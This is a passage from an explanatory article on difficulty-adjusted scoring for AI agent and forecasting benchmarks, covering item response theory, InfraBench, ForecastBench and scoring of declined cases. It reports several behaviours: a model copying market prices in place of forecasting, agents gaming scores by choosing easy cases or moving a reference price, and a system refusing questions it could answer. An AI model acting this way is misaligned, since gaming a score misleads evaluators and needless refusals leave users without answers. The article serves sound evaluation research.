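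If a case has difficulty 0.5 and *a* is 3, two agents with abilities of 1 and 0 have 82% and 18% chances of answering correctly. If *a* is 0.2, their chances are 52% and 48%, so the result is almost no evidence of which agent is better. The estimate of ability therefore depends on a count of correct answers weighted by *a*.

Other versions add a floor, to account for agents that guess correctly, and a ceiling, to account for strong agents that still make mistakes. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use the ceiling to find wrong answer keys. Without a ceiling, a question with a wrong key can appear very difficult, because few agents give the "correct" answer. But stronger agents do better on a truly difficult question and tend to do worse on one with a wrong key.

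Land and Bikel fitted their model to the answers of 114 language models on about 21,000 questions, and ranked the questions by how well this second pattern described them. A language model that combined several strong models' opinions judged that 95% of the top 200 had wrong answer keys, so this figure measures agreement with other AI systems rather than with human experts. Evaluators still have good reason to check the hardest cases by hand before using their difficulty to adjust scores.

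All these models assume that one number describes an agent's ability across all cases, although an evaluator can fit a separate ability for each attribute. They also usually assume that, once an agent's other results are taken into account, whether it decided a case is unrelated to how well it would have done on it. Merkle and colleagues warn that this assumption may fail when forecasters can choose easy questions.

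### Extend it to probability forecasts

The models above need answers that are right or wrong, whereas forecasters state probabilities. Merkle and colleagues take the probability each forecaster gave to the outcome that actually happened and convert it to a scale without limits. They then model the result as

converted forecast = question's easiness at that time + discrimination × ability + chance.

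How easy a question is depends on how many days remain until it is settled, and all but one of the questions became easier as that date approached. A score adjusted for difficulty therefore penalizes a poor forecast less when it is made three months ahead than when the same forecast is made a day ahead, whereas an ordinary Brier score penalizes both equally.

The model has a serious drawback as a scoring rule, because its ability estimate isn't proper. Merkle and colleagues show that it encourages a forecaster who is unsure of a probability to report the median of the range they're considering, not the mean. It also rewards extreme forecasts that turn out right and penalizes extreme mistakes only lightly. They consider rewarding risk in this way attractive, but it could be a fault when scoring an agent that people rely on to say how sure it is.

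*An IRT forecasting model*, by Bo, Budescu and colleagues (2017), builds the Brier score into the model instead. The researchers rounded each forecast to one of six values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, so that only a few scores were possible. With scores running from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), the model gives each possible score *s* a weight of

exp(*a*(1 − *s*)(ability − difficulty)),

apart from a further adjustment for each score level. Dividing by the sum of the weights gives the probability of that score. A higher ability shifts probability toward better scores, and does so fastest on questions with high discrimination. The resulting estimate of ability is, in effect, a Brier score that gives more weight to the questions that separate good forecasters from bad ones.

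Bo and colleagues tested whether three years of results could predict people's Brier scores in the fourth year of the same tournament. Among 130 forecasters, Bo and colleagues' ability estimates explained 39% of the variation in those scores, past Brier scores explained 37%, and estimates from Merkle and colleagues' model explained 7%. The ability estimates may have improved so little on a plain average of past scores because they came from people who had answered most of the same questions, which left little difference in difficulty to correct for. The comparison also put Merkle and colleagues' model at a disadvantage, because that model doesn't aim to predict Brier scores.

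Merkle and colleagues ran a different test. They calculated each measure from only ten forecasts per new forecaster, then checked how well it predicted its own value on 66 later forecasts. The average correlation was 0.48 for Brier scores, 0.59 for the standardized version and 0.73 for the model's ability estimates. The model's estimates are clearly more stable, but this doesn't show that they measure skill better, because the test didn't compare the three measures against a common standard.

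Bo and colleagues also simulated forecasters who skipped many questions. With complete data, the estimated abilities correlated at 0.97 with the true ones. With 80% of forecasts missing at random, the correlation was 0.88, and it was 0.85 when the chance of skipping depended on the forecaster's skill. These results are encouraging for evaluators whose agents answer different questions, but the simulation didn't include forecasters who skip the questions they expect to get wrong, which a raw average rewards.

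The discrimination weights can give forecasters little credit for predicting a surprise. In the tournament data, the model fitted 22 of the 157 events poorly, and many of these had ended in a surprise. Their average discrimination was only 0.3, compared with 2.3 over all events.

Prophet Arena supplements its default Brier score with a score from a variant of Bo and colleagues' model. Li writes that the fitted model can be used either to rank language models by their estimated ability or to weight their Brier scores by each event's discrimination. The two methods agreed closely in early results. In August 2025 the team was considering making the weighted Brier score the default once it had enough events and language models to fit the model well.

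### Few agents and many cases

Prophet Arena's need for more language models is common among AI benchmarks. They often have thousands of questions but only dozens of agents, whereas item response theory was developed for tests with a few dozen questions and thousands of students.

Estimating the difficulty of questions more precisely takes more models rather than more questions. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, simulated between 25 and 1,000 language models answering 100 questions. The error in the questions' estimated difficulty and discrimination shrank in proportion to one over the square root of the number of models, so halving it would take four times as many models. The error in the models' estimated abilities shrank in the same way with the number of questions. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for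 Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that more questions gave better estimates of ability but generally did little for the estimates of the questions themselves.

Running one agent many times doesn't help much either. Takayama and Shimizu point out that repeated runs reduce the noise in that agent's results but don't add a new respondent. Closely related agents pose a similar problem because they tend to fail on the same cases. Land and Bikel chose their 114 models so that no two models' patterns of right and wrong answers correlated at 0.8 or more.

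One remedy is to estimate fewer parameters. The software example uses one difficulty for all routine changes and one for all hard changes, instead of 1,000 separate ones. Similarly, the first stage of Land and Bikel's method uses one discrimination value for all the questions in a subset.

Another remedy is to get more information from each answer. Some language models provide the probability they give to each option in a multiple-choice question. Takayama and Shimizu ran simulations that started with 100 models giving only right-or-wrong answers. Adding 50 models that provide probabilities improved the estimates for the questions slightly more than adding another 100 of the original kind. The probabilities were less noisy than the right-or-wrong answers by design, so the size of the gain in practice is uncertain.

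Evaluators can also pool several benchmarks, but few agents appear on more than one. Ge and colleagues get around this by splitting an agent's ability into two parts:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(model's ability + scaffold's ability − difficulty))).

Two benchmarks with no agents in common can still be linked through the language models or scaffolds they share. This assumes that a good scaffold helps every model equally. Ge and colleagues caution that the assumption may fail as developers increasingly train models together with their own scaffolds.

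Pooling also requires a test to measure the same thing wherever it is run. Takayama and Shimizu found 22 language models with results on the same exam questions from two public leaderboards. One leaderboard recorded whether the model's answer was right, and the other recorded the probability the model gave to the right option. The first tended to produce higher ability estimates for the same models. An evaluator who ignored this would mistake a difference between leaderboards for a difference between agents.

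### Weight checks by how often agents fail them

A single case can contain easy and hard parts. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that run computing infrastructure, for example by restoring a damaged database. Each of 18 combinations of agent software and language model attempted each of 12 tasks three times. Automatic checks tested the results, with several checks for most tasks. If every check had equal weight, an agent could pass the easy ones, fail the one that matters and still score close to 1.

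Gao and colleagues therefore weight each check by how rarely agents pass it:

weight = (1 − pass rate) + 0.1.

The fewer attempts pass a check, the more weight it gets, from 0.1 if every attempt passes to 1.1 if none does. The score for a task is the total weight of the checks passed divided by the total weight of all its checks. In an example from Gao and colleagues, an agent passes seven of eight checks but misses the hardest, and the weighting lowers its score from 0.875 to about 0.53. Those numbers would fit if no attempt passed the missed check and the other seven had an average pass rate of about 92%.

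One of the tasks, based on a real incident at a university computing center, shows the effect on actual agents. Strong attempts repaired the service and passed 14 of 15 checks, but left a marker showing the incident was still open. Only 1 of 54 attempts removed the marker, which gives that check a weight of about 1.08. Several of the best-performing combinations average 0.50 on this task, though passing 14 of 15 checks would score 0.93 with equal weights.

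The method needs every agent's result on every check, and its main assumption is that a check with a low pass rate deserves more credit. But the check might be faulty, or agents might neglect it because the visible result doesn't depend on it. The open incident marker looks more like a case of neglect than of difficulty. InfraBench gives the most weight to a check that every agent fails, which shrinks the differences between agents on the rest of the task. Such a check would have little influence under item response theory, because it provides no information about which agent is better.

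The weights also depend on which agents were tested. Gao and colleagues calculated them once and froze them so that adding a new agent doesn't change published scores. But as new agents arrive, the weights will describe an older generation.

This weighting doesn't correct for some agents getting easier tasks than others. InfraBench counts all 12 tasks equally, and a perfect result scores 1 whether the task is easy or hard, so an agent that could choose its tasks would still gain by choosing easy ones. InfraBench prevents this by giving every agent the same tasks and scoring missing attempts as zero.

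### Use the time a skilled human needs

The time a skilled person needs for a task can measure its difficulty. Unlike a pass rate, this time doesn't depend on which agents take the test, so it stays fixed as agents improve. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, uses it to define a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

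Human time and difficulty estimated from agents' results appear to be closely linked. Ge and colleagues cite work by Liu and others (2026), who found that the difficulty in an item response model rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time:

difficulty = *c* + *k* × log(human time).

Putting this into the Rasch model gives a 50% chance of success when log(human time) = (ability − *c*) / *k*. We can therefore express an agent's ability as a length of time, called its horizon, and each doubling of the horizon is the same increase in ability. Suppose doubling a task's length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.6. An agent with a one-hour horizon would then succeed on 77% of 15-minute tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks. If it took only the 15-minute tasks, its raw average would rise to 77%, but its expected horizon would still be one hour.

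The method needs completion times from people who know the work, which are expensive to collect for long tasks. It also needs tasks that the agent fails reasonably often. If an agent completes nearly all the tasks, the results show only that its horizon is longer than most of them. The best models have reached that point. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

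The main assumption is that whatever makes a task slow for people also makes it hard for agents. The straight-line relationship between the two holds only on average, so there can be many exceptions, such as a long but repetitive edit that an agent does easily. The assumption looks much weaker for forecasting questions. For example, people need little time to consider a coin flip, and more time wouldn't improve their forecast.

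### Predict difficulty from the task

An evaluator may need to know how hard a case is before any agent or person has tried it. Ge and colleagues predict this for programming tasks, much as New York's risk model does for patients, in three steps:

1. They fit a Rasch model to existing results, which gives a difficulty for every task that agents have tried.
2. They describe each task with numbers. Some come from a language model that grades the task on 15 questions, such as how easy it is to verify a solution, and others from a language model's internal representation of the text.
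3. They fit a linear formula that predicts difficulty from these numbers, and use it on new tasks.

A task's predicted difficulty and an agent's known ability together give the agent's predicted chance of success. Ge and colleagues measured the accuracy of these predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted chance than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect sorting gives 1. The table compares predictions for new tasks on four benchmarks.

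| Benchmark | Agent's average success rate only | With predicted difficulty | With difficulty estimated from all results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.945 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.763 | 0.918 |
| GSO | 0.718 | 0.787 | 0.916 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.792 | 0.932 |

The last column is an upper limit, because the model had already seen the results it was predicting. Using task descriptions closed 30% to 54% of the gap between ignoring difficulty and this limit. Predictions were worse for an entirely new benchmark, where the best AUC was 0.696 for SWE-bench Pro and 0.743 for GSO, compared with 0.571 and 0.637 when ignoring difficulty. Ge and colleagues call such predictions a coarse first estimate.

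On SWE-bench Verified, describing the existing code, the tests and a correct solution as well as the problem statement raised the AUC of the graded features from 0.786 to 0.845. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the additions made almost no difference. An evaluator's estimate of difficulty can use information, such as a correct solution, that the agent lacked when it decided whether to take the case.

The method assumes that new tasks resemble the ones in the existing results. To compare an agent's successes with the number expected, as New York does with deaths, an evaluator also needs the predicted probabilities to be right on average. A good AUC doesn't guarantee this, because it shows only that the model can sort likely successes from likely failures. If the model predicted 60% for tasks on which typical agents succeed 80% of the time, every agent that took those tasks would look better than it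 is.

A difficulty estimate also depends on whose answers it is based on. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Park and colleagues had various language models answer questions from a database course, then estimated each question's difficulty from the models' answers. These estimates correlated at only 0.348 with the questions' difficulty for students. If agents and people differ this much in which cases they find hard, an evaluator comparing them needs a separate difficulty estimate for each group.

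## Where does difficulty adjustment go wrong?

ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute, depends on difficulty adjustment for its best-known result. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from *superforecasters*, people who did consistently well in earlier forecasting tournaments. Raw scores couldn't support that conclusion, because the superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024, while the leading AI systems answered later questions, which might have been easier.

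### How ForecastBench adjusts its scores

Every two weeks, the institute releases 500 questions of two types. *Dataset questions* come from templates filled in with figures from public databases. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, 2025) gives the example of whether the Philippines will have more riots over 30 days than its recent average. *Market questions*, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030, come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

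A forecaster's overall score is the average of two scores, one for market questions and one for dataset questions. The superforecasters have 57 settled market questions and 521 settled dataset questions, so each market question counts about nine times as much as a dataset question.

To adjust a Brier score, the institute subtracts an estimate of the question's difficulty. For dataset questions, it estimates difficulty with a model of forecaster and question effects, as described in the previous section. For market questions on the *tournament* leaderboard, where entrants may use any tools, the difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts are due. (On a separate *baseline* leaderboard, for language models without tools, the institute uses estimated question effects for both types.)

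Suppose the market price gives an event a 30% chance and a forecaster says 40%. If the event happens, the forecaster's Brier score is 0.36 and the market's is 0.49. Subtracting the market's score from the forecaster's gives an adjusted score of −0.13. Lower is better, and zero means the forecaster did as well as the market. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* notes that this adjustment keeps the Brier score proper. The forecaster's stated probability doesn't affect the amount subtracted, so forecasters still get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

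Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous author writing in *The Copier Line*, gives the rules for missing forecasts. An AI system must answer 95% of the questions to appear on the leaderboard, and the institute fills in any missing forecasts at 0.5. If the market price is the true probability *m*, a forecaster who skips a question does worse than the market by (0.5 − *m*)² on average. This gap is 0.20 at a price of 95% and zero at 50%, so a weak forecaster could still gain a little by skipping the most uncertain questions.

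*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used an earlier, more generous rule that filled in missing market forecasts with the crowd's forecast. Under the present adjustment, a skipped question would then score zero, which is better than most entrants' average.

The institute tested its adjustment in a simulation, which Dominus cites from the methodology addendum. The table shows how closely each scoring method's ranking matched the true ranking, with 1 being a perfect match.

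| Scoring method | Rank correlation with true skill |
|---|---|
| Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | 0.91 |
| Peer score (compares forecasters on the same question) | 0.81 |
| Skill score (measures improvement on a reference forecast) | 0.78 |
| Raw Brier score | 0.64 |

Some of the simulated scenarios used questions for which difficulty for the market was an unusually poor guide to difficulty for the forecasters. The results are good evidence that adjusting for difficulty is better than not adjusting. But a ranking with an overall correlation of 0.91 can still put two forecasters with similar scores in the wrong order, and the dispute over AI and superforecasters is about a small gap at the top.

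### Subtracting too much on hard questions

Subtracting the market's whole error is fair only if everyone else's error rises by the same amount as the market's on harder questions. Dominus checked this on 423,396 forecasts of settled market questions. For each extra unit of squared error in the market price, the average forecaster's rose by only 0.674. The adjustment therefore subtracts about a third too much on questions the market got badly wrong, and too little on those it got nearly right.

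If the market's average Brier score is 0.05 on one set of questions and 0.20 on another, the average forecaster's raw score would be about 0.10 worse on the second set. The adjustment subtracts 0.15 more on that set, so the same forecaster's adjusted score would be about 0.05 better there. That difference is nearly three times the superforecasters' lead over the market (0.0173).

Caution can produce much of this pattern, even if forecasters have no special knowledge of hard questions. A forecaster who always says 50% has a Brier score of 0.25 on every question. When an event with a market probability of 5% happens, the market's score is 0.90, so this forecaster appears to have beaten it by a wide margin.

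Dominus also grouped the questions by how far the price was from 50%, a grouping that doesn't depend on the outcomes. The average forecaster did best relative to the market when the price was near 50%, with an adjusted score 0.035 better than when the price was near 0% or 100%. Caution could explain this too, since a forecast that leans toward 50% is close to the price in the first case and far from it in the second.

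Adjustment can thus reverse the original problem. A forecaster who chooses questions can improve a raw Brier score by picking nearly certain ones, whereas an average forecaster would gain under ForecastBench's adjustment by picking uncertain ones. The coverage rule leaves little room to do this within a round, but forecasters who enter different rounds can still get different mixes of easy and uncertain questions.

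Subtracting only 67.4% of the market's error would suit the average forecaster but not everyone. The error of someone who copies the market price rises one for one with the market's, while the error of someone who always says 50% doesn't rise at all. With the smaller subtraction, the copier would score about 0.05 better on the easy set in the example above than on the hard one. The institute chose to subtract the full amount so that a forecaster could rank above the market only by outperforming it. That is reasonable if the standard is beating the market, but it doesn't make the score equally fair for all mixes of questions.

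This fault hardly affects the superforecasters' result. Dominus estimated how their mix of questions would affect a strong forecaster, using the 90 entries that beat the market or were statistically level with it. For those entries, the difference between the most and least certain prices was only 0.013. The superforecasters had more questions than usual with middling prices and fewer with nearly certain ones, but the effects almost cancelled out. Correcting for the mix changed their adjusted score from −0.0173 to −0.0179, slightly in their favor.

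### A published score that moves on its own

ForecastBench converts its adjusted scores to a scale called the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (2026):

Brier Index = (1 − √(average Brier score)) × 100.

Higher scores are better. Perfect foresight scores 100, and always saying 50% scores 50. Someone who says 70% for every event that happens and 30% for every event that doesn't would score 70. A score of 70 therefore doesn't mean that 70% of the forecasts were right.

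Taking the square root makes the index improper. With one question, the index is the percentage the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, the same improper rule as in the first section's die example. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect 58 points by reporting 70% and 70 points by reporting 100%.

Kučinskas and colleagues originally called the index proper because it ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score. They withdrew the claim in March 2026 after readers objected. Matching the Brier score's ranking doesn't make the index proper, because a forecaster chooses a probability before knowing the outcome, and the expected value of a square root generally differs from the square root of the expected value.

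The distortion shrinks as the number of questions grows, because the average Brier score becomes more predictable. In an example with ten independent questions, each with a true probability of 70%, the best forecast was very close to 70%. ForecastBench averages over hundreds of questions before taking the square root, so the distortion matters little there. It would matter much more if an evaluator calculated the index for each question and then averaged the results, because that would reward extreme forecasts and could change the ranking.

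A larger problem comes from the number that the institute adds before taking the square root. An adjusted score can be negative, so the institute adds back the average difficulty of all the settled market questions. For market questions, the published figure is therefore

(1 − √(adjusted score + average difficulty)) × 100,

and it changes whenever the average difficulty does. The table uses figures from Dominus, with the April average worked out from the published scores.

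| | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' adjusted score | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Average difficulty of market questions | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| Superforecasters' published index | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Index for copying the due-date price | 76.3 | 72.3 |

The superforecasters lost 4.7 points because other people's newer questions had raised the average. The superforecasters hadn't changed any forecasts, and the questions they had answered hadn't become harder. One more of their questions was settled in July, but this barely affected their adjusted score.

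The drift also makes progress look smaller than it is. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that the best AI system scored 75.8 on market questions in April, and that a system from Cassi AI led with 76.6 in August. The April leader's adjusted score would have been only about 71.8 on the August scale, so the real gain was nearly five points, not less than one.

Ratios are just as unreliable. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, converted the April scores back to Brier scores of 0.039 for the superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI system. It concluded that the AI system's error was about 50% larger. Converting the same two adjusted scores with August's average difficulty gives about 0.060 and 0.079, which makes the AI system's error 33% larger. The superforecasters' actual Brier score on those market questions was 0.083, higher than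 either converted score.

The drift doesn't explain why an AI system overtook the superforecasters. On each day, the institute adds the same number to everyone's adjusted score, which can't change the order. Cassi's system has an adjusted score of −0.0220, which is better than −0.0173 whatever the average difficulty. Evaluators who want to compare scores from different dates can publish the adjusted score, as Dominus recommends. They could also freeze the average, as InfraBench did with its weights, though the frozen average would gradually stop describing the current questions.

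### Copying the reference

For each market question, ForecastBench shows tournament entrants the market price from ten days before forecasts are due, so an entrant can submit that price without forecasting. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 came close to doing this. Its forecasts had a 0.994 correlation with the prices it was shown, and it gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. It was also the best language model on market questions at the time, ahead of several newer ones.

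Difficulty adjustment doesn't remove the benefit of copying. The preprint *Beyond Brier* points out that subtracting for difficulty can't reorder forecasters who answer the same questions, so a copier keeps its place in the ranking. The adjustment does provide a clear reference point for how much copying is worth.

Copying the price on the due date gives an adjusted score of exactly zero, or 72.26 on the August index. The displayed price is ten days older and so slightly less accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.0843, compared with 0.0767 for the due-date price. Dominus calculates that someone who copied the displayed price would have scored 70.93 on the index. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored that or lower. The superforecasters scored 4.67 points above it, and Cassi's system scored 5.67 above it.

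The institute runs some language models on the same questions with and without the price, which shows how much of a score can come from the price. Without the price, the models' median index was 51.5, barely better than always saying 50%. With it, the median was 68.1, still below what they would have scored by copying the price. A reader who saw only the 68.1 might think the models had considerable forecasting skill.

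In a stricter test, Dominus compared 527 entries with the price on the due date. After correcting for the number of comparisons, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters each beat the market at the 5% significance level when tested alone. Others had singled out both before the analysis, so they weren't picked for their results. Still, chance alone would produce about two results that good among the 90 entries that weren't clearly worse than the market.

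A forecast close to the market price doesn't prove that the forecaster copied it. Two well-informed forecasters may agree because they have the same evidence, and the superforecasters saw the prices too. One superforecaster wrote that the current price of 36% seemed about right. Outside teams don't publish the instructions they give their systems, so Dominus claims only that many forecasts resemble the price.

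An agent that scores worse than the market may still have something to add. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that did worse than market prices on a set of questions from busy prediction markets, but combining its forecasts with the prices gave better results than the prices alone.

This can happen when the agent and the market make different mistakes. Suppose the market typically misses the true probability by 10 percentage points and the agent by 15, and their errors are independent. A mixture with 70% weight on the market would typically miss by about 8.3 points. An agent that copied the market would score better than this agent but would add nothing to the mixture. An evaluator who already has the market price should therefore test the mixture as well as the agent.

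Another remedy is to hide the market's price from the agent. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) tests language models that can search for evidence but can't see the price. When the models did have the price, they all moved toward the crowd's forecast without reliably beating it. The price is harder to hide from an agent that can freely use the web, because the agent can find the same market or a similar one. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system matched the market on US interest-rate decisions. When explaining one forecast, the system wrote that it had relied heavily on market-based trackers.

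An agent might also influence the reference used to score it. Karger and colleagues originally scored forecasts on unsettled market questions against the platform's latest crowd forecast, so someone with an account on the platform could improve their score by moving the crowd's forecast toward their own. Scoring against the final outcome removes that incentive, but the market price on the due date still sets the difficulty. Moving the price away from the eventual outcome would make a question look harder and raise the adjusted score of everyone who answered it, which would help them against forecasters from other rounds. The institute selects heavily traded questions, where moving the price should cost more.

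### Faulty questions that look hard

When a platform records the wrong outcome, a well-informed market's forecast can look terrible. Suppose the market price implies a 95% chance of an event, the event happens, and the platform mistakenly records that it didn't. The market's squared error is then 0.9025 instead of 0.0025, so the adjustment treats an easy question as extremely hard.

| Forecast | Adjusted score with the correct outcome | Adjusted score with the wrong outcome |
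|---|---|---|
| 99% | −0.002 | +0.078 |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | +0.158 | −0.543 |

The adjustment protects the forecaster who agreed with the market, whose raw score would have been very poor. But it also gives a very large reward to the forecaster who said 60%, even though that was a poor forecast. Over 57 questions, this one question would improve that forecaster's average by about 0.012, more than two thirds of the superforecasters' lead over the market.

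A real upset has the same effect on the scores, so evaluators can't identify faulty questions from the scores alone. The previous section described how Land and Bikel found likely errors in answer keys by looking for questions on which stronger models did worse. ForecastBench's evaluators could start with the questions the market got most wrong. They would need to check the recorded outcomes against other evidence rather than remove those questions, because removing real upsets would make the market look better than it was.

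### Difficulty that differs between agents

Dataset questions don't have a market price, so their difficulty has to be estimated from forecasters' results. The institute's model assumes that a question adds the same amount to every forecaster's expected error. But people and language models have different strengths. The institute suggests that language models may have an advantage on dataset questions, which involve looking up a lot of data and working out how often similar events have happened. Good Judgment adds that developers now know the question types and data sources, which were new to the superforecasters in 2024.

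If most of the results come from language models, the difficulty estimate will mainly reflect how hard a question is for them. Superforecasters who do badly on a question that is easy for language models will then look less skilled, even if most people would have found it hard.

The comparison between years is especially fragile. GPT-4.5 shared no questions with the superforecasters, so Bastani and colleagues had to compare them through other models that linked the earlier questions to the later ones. This works only if the linking models' skill stays the same, but a language model's forecasts may get worse as more time passes after its knowledge cutoff.

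Suppose the linking models' Brier scores worsen by 0.02 for this reason. The statistical model would attribute the change to harder questions and give every newer entrant 0.02 of undeserved credit, which equals the 2025 gap between GPT-4.5's adjusted score of 0.101 and the superforecasters' 0.081. The institute limits the problem by excluding models more than a year past their knowledge cutoff when it estimates difficulty, but a model can still get worse during that year.

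The institute acknowledges that its extrapolation from the 2024 human forecasts becomes less reliable over time, and warns that results may change as more questions are settled and that many of the uncertainty ranges overlap substantially. It considers the evidence more consistent with AI systems matching superforecasters than outperforming them, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. Good Judgment objects that the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters usually do better in teams. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the argument, but no difficulty adjustment could correct for that difference in working conditions.

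Giving people and AI systems the same questions at the same time avoids the extrapolation. Metaculus does this in a contest. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference well within what chance could produce (*p* = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by about 20 points. The uncertainty in the latest result doesn't come from estimating the difficulty of questions that only one side answered.

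## How should a case that the agent declines be counted?

An agent that can pass work to someone else leaves some cases unanswered, and how an evaluator counts them can determine which agent ranks first. This problem did not arise in Metaculus's contest, because both teams answered the same questions.

In the software example, agent A decides all 1,000 changes and agent B declines the 200 hard ones. The table gives each agent's average score per assigned change, except in the first row, which averages over only the changes each agent decided. The reviewer from the earlier comparison is right on 55% of the hard changes, and a specialist is right on 80%.

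| How the evaluator counts a declined change | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves it out | 0.890 | 0.930 |
| Counts it as wrong | 0.890 | 0.744 |
| Gives it 0, with 1 for right and −1 for wrong | 0.780 | 0.688 |
| Gives it 0, with 1 for right and −4 for wrong | 0.450 | 0.520 |
| Fills in the reviewer's average result | 0.890 | 0.854 |
| Counts the specialist's result, before costs | 0.890 | 0.904 |

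Leaving declined changes out of the score rewards easy decisions, because an agent can most reliably get a high average by deciding only the safest change. Counting them as wrong rewards guessing, since any guess with some chance of being right then has a higher expected score than declining, even if a wrong approval would do far more harm than a delay.

Filling in the reviewer's result makes sense if that reviewer, or someone equally good, would actually handle the changes B declines. If a specialist handles them instead, the evaluator can count the specialist's decisions. B and the specialist together get 904 changes right, which beats A's 890, but they also use the specialist's time. If the time for each review is worth *c* right decisions, their score is 904 − 200*c*, which beats A's only if *c* is below 0.07.

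This last method suits a buyer who wants to know which arrangement works best. It is a poor measure of B's own skill, because the specialist made 160 of the 904 correct decisions.

### When does answering pay?

Suppose a right decision scores 1, a wrong one scores −*k*, and declining scores 0. If the agent has a probability *p* of being right, deciding has an expected score of

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*).

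This is above zero when *p*(1 + *k*) is greater than *k*, so deciding pays when

*p* > *k*/(*k* + 1).

The value on the right is the *confidence threshold*. It is 0.5 for *k* = 1, 0.75 for *k* = 3 and 0.8 for *k* = 4. With no penalty for mistakes (*k* = 0), it is zero, so guessing always raises the expected score. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) puts the threshold *t* directly into the scores, giving 1 − *t* for a right answer and −*t* for a wrong one. Dividing both by 1 − *t* gives the rule above with *k* = *t*/(1 − *t*), so the two versions rank agents identically.

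The choice of *k* can reverse a ranking. A leads B for any *k* below about 2.7, and B leads above that. At *k* = 4, A loses 150 points by deciding the hard changes, because its 65% chance of being right is below the threshold of 0.8. If A declined them it would score 600, against 520 for B. B's lead at *k* = 4 therefore comes from declining at the right time, since A is still better at judging the changes they both decide. (Whether language models respond to such a threshold when someone tells them about it is a matter for the next section.)

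Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, applied *k* = 4 to three commercial systems that answer questions from a supplied set of documents. They asked each system 1,000 questions three times.

| System | Right, of all questions | Declined | Right, of answered questions | Score at *k* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 96.8% | 0.2% | 97.0% | 0.793 |
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 98.0% | 0.862 |
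| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 97.5% | 0.767 |

Gemini ranks first if declining counts as a wrong answer, and OpenAI ranks first once each mistake loses four points, although its lead over Gemini narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for multiple comparisons. Do Rosario and colleagues work for CustomGPT.ai, which finished last on their measure.

The change in order comes partly from the penalty and partly from how the scoring handled 18 questions whose answers weren't in the documents. Any answer to those questions counted as wrong, even a correct one, and Gemini answered nearly all of them. In the results reported by do Rosario and colleagues, OpenAI leads at every *k* from 1 to 9. Without that rule, Gemini would still be ahead at *k* = 1, and OpenAI would overtake it a little below *k* = 2.

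A system can also decline too readily. In pilot runs, a third of the CustomGPT.ai system's failures were refusals to answer when it had already retrieved the answer. The final test instructed the OpenAI and Gemini systems, but not CustomGPT.ai's, to decline unsupported questions, so the three systems' rates of declining aren't strictly comparable.

### Who should set the penalty?

The people who bear the costs of the work should set the penalty for a wrong decision based on those costs, before they see any results. They should measure both the gain from a right decision and the loss from a wrong one against what happens when the agent declines. Suppose that passing a change to a human costs $30 and the human always gets it right. A right decision by the agent saves $30, while a wrong one saves $30 but causes $150 of damage, for a net loss of $120. The penalty *k* is the loss divided by the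 gain, 120/30 = 4.

One value of *k* may not fit every case. Wrongly approving a change to payment software does more harm than wrongly approving a change to its documentation, and wrongly rejecting a good change has different consequences. The harm can also fall on different people. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) gives the example of a lender. The lender loses money when a borrower defaults, but refusing someone who would have repaid mostly hurts the applicant. A lender who sets the penalties alone has little reason to count the applicant's loss.

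Real humans make mistakes too, and that changes the threshold. If whoever takes over is right with probability *h*, and passing the case on costs *c* points, then passing has an expected score of *h* − *k*(1 − *h*) − *c*. The agent should decide when

*p* > *h* − *c*/(*k* + 1).

With *k* = 4 and no penalty for passing, the threshold on the hard changes is 0.55 if the reviewer takes over and 0.80 if the specialist does. A, at 65%, should therefore decide them if the reviewer takes over and decline them if the specialist does. A flat score of 0 for declining does not reflect this difference. It is reasonable for a test where nobody takes over, if leaving a case undecided does no harm.

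### Why do totals work better than averages?

If a difficulty-adjusted score is averaged over decided cases only, an agent can still raise it by choosing which cases to decide. The table shows how A compares with the reviewer when A decides different parts of its work.

| A decides | Total above reviewer | Average per decided change | Average per assigned change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 changes | +60 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
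| Only the 800 routine changes | +40 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
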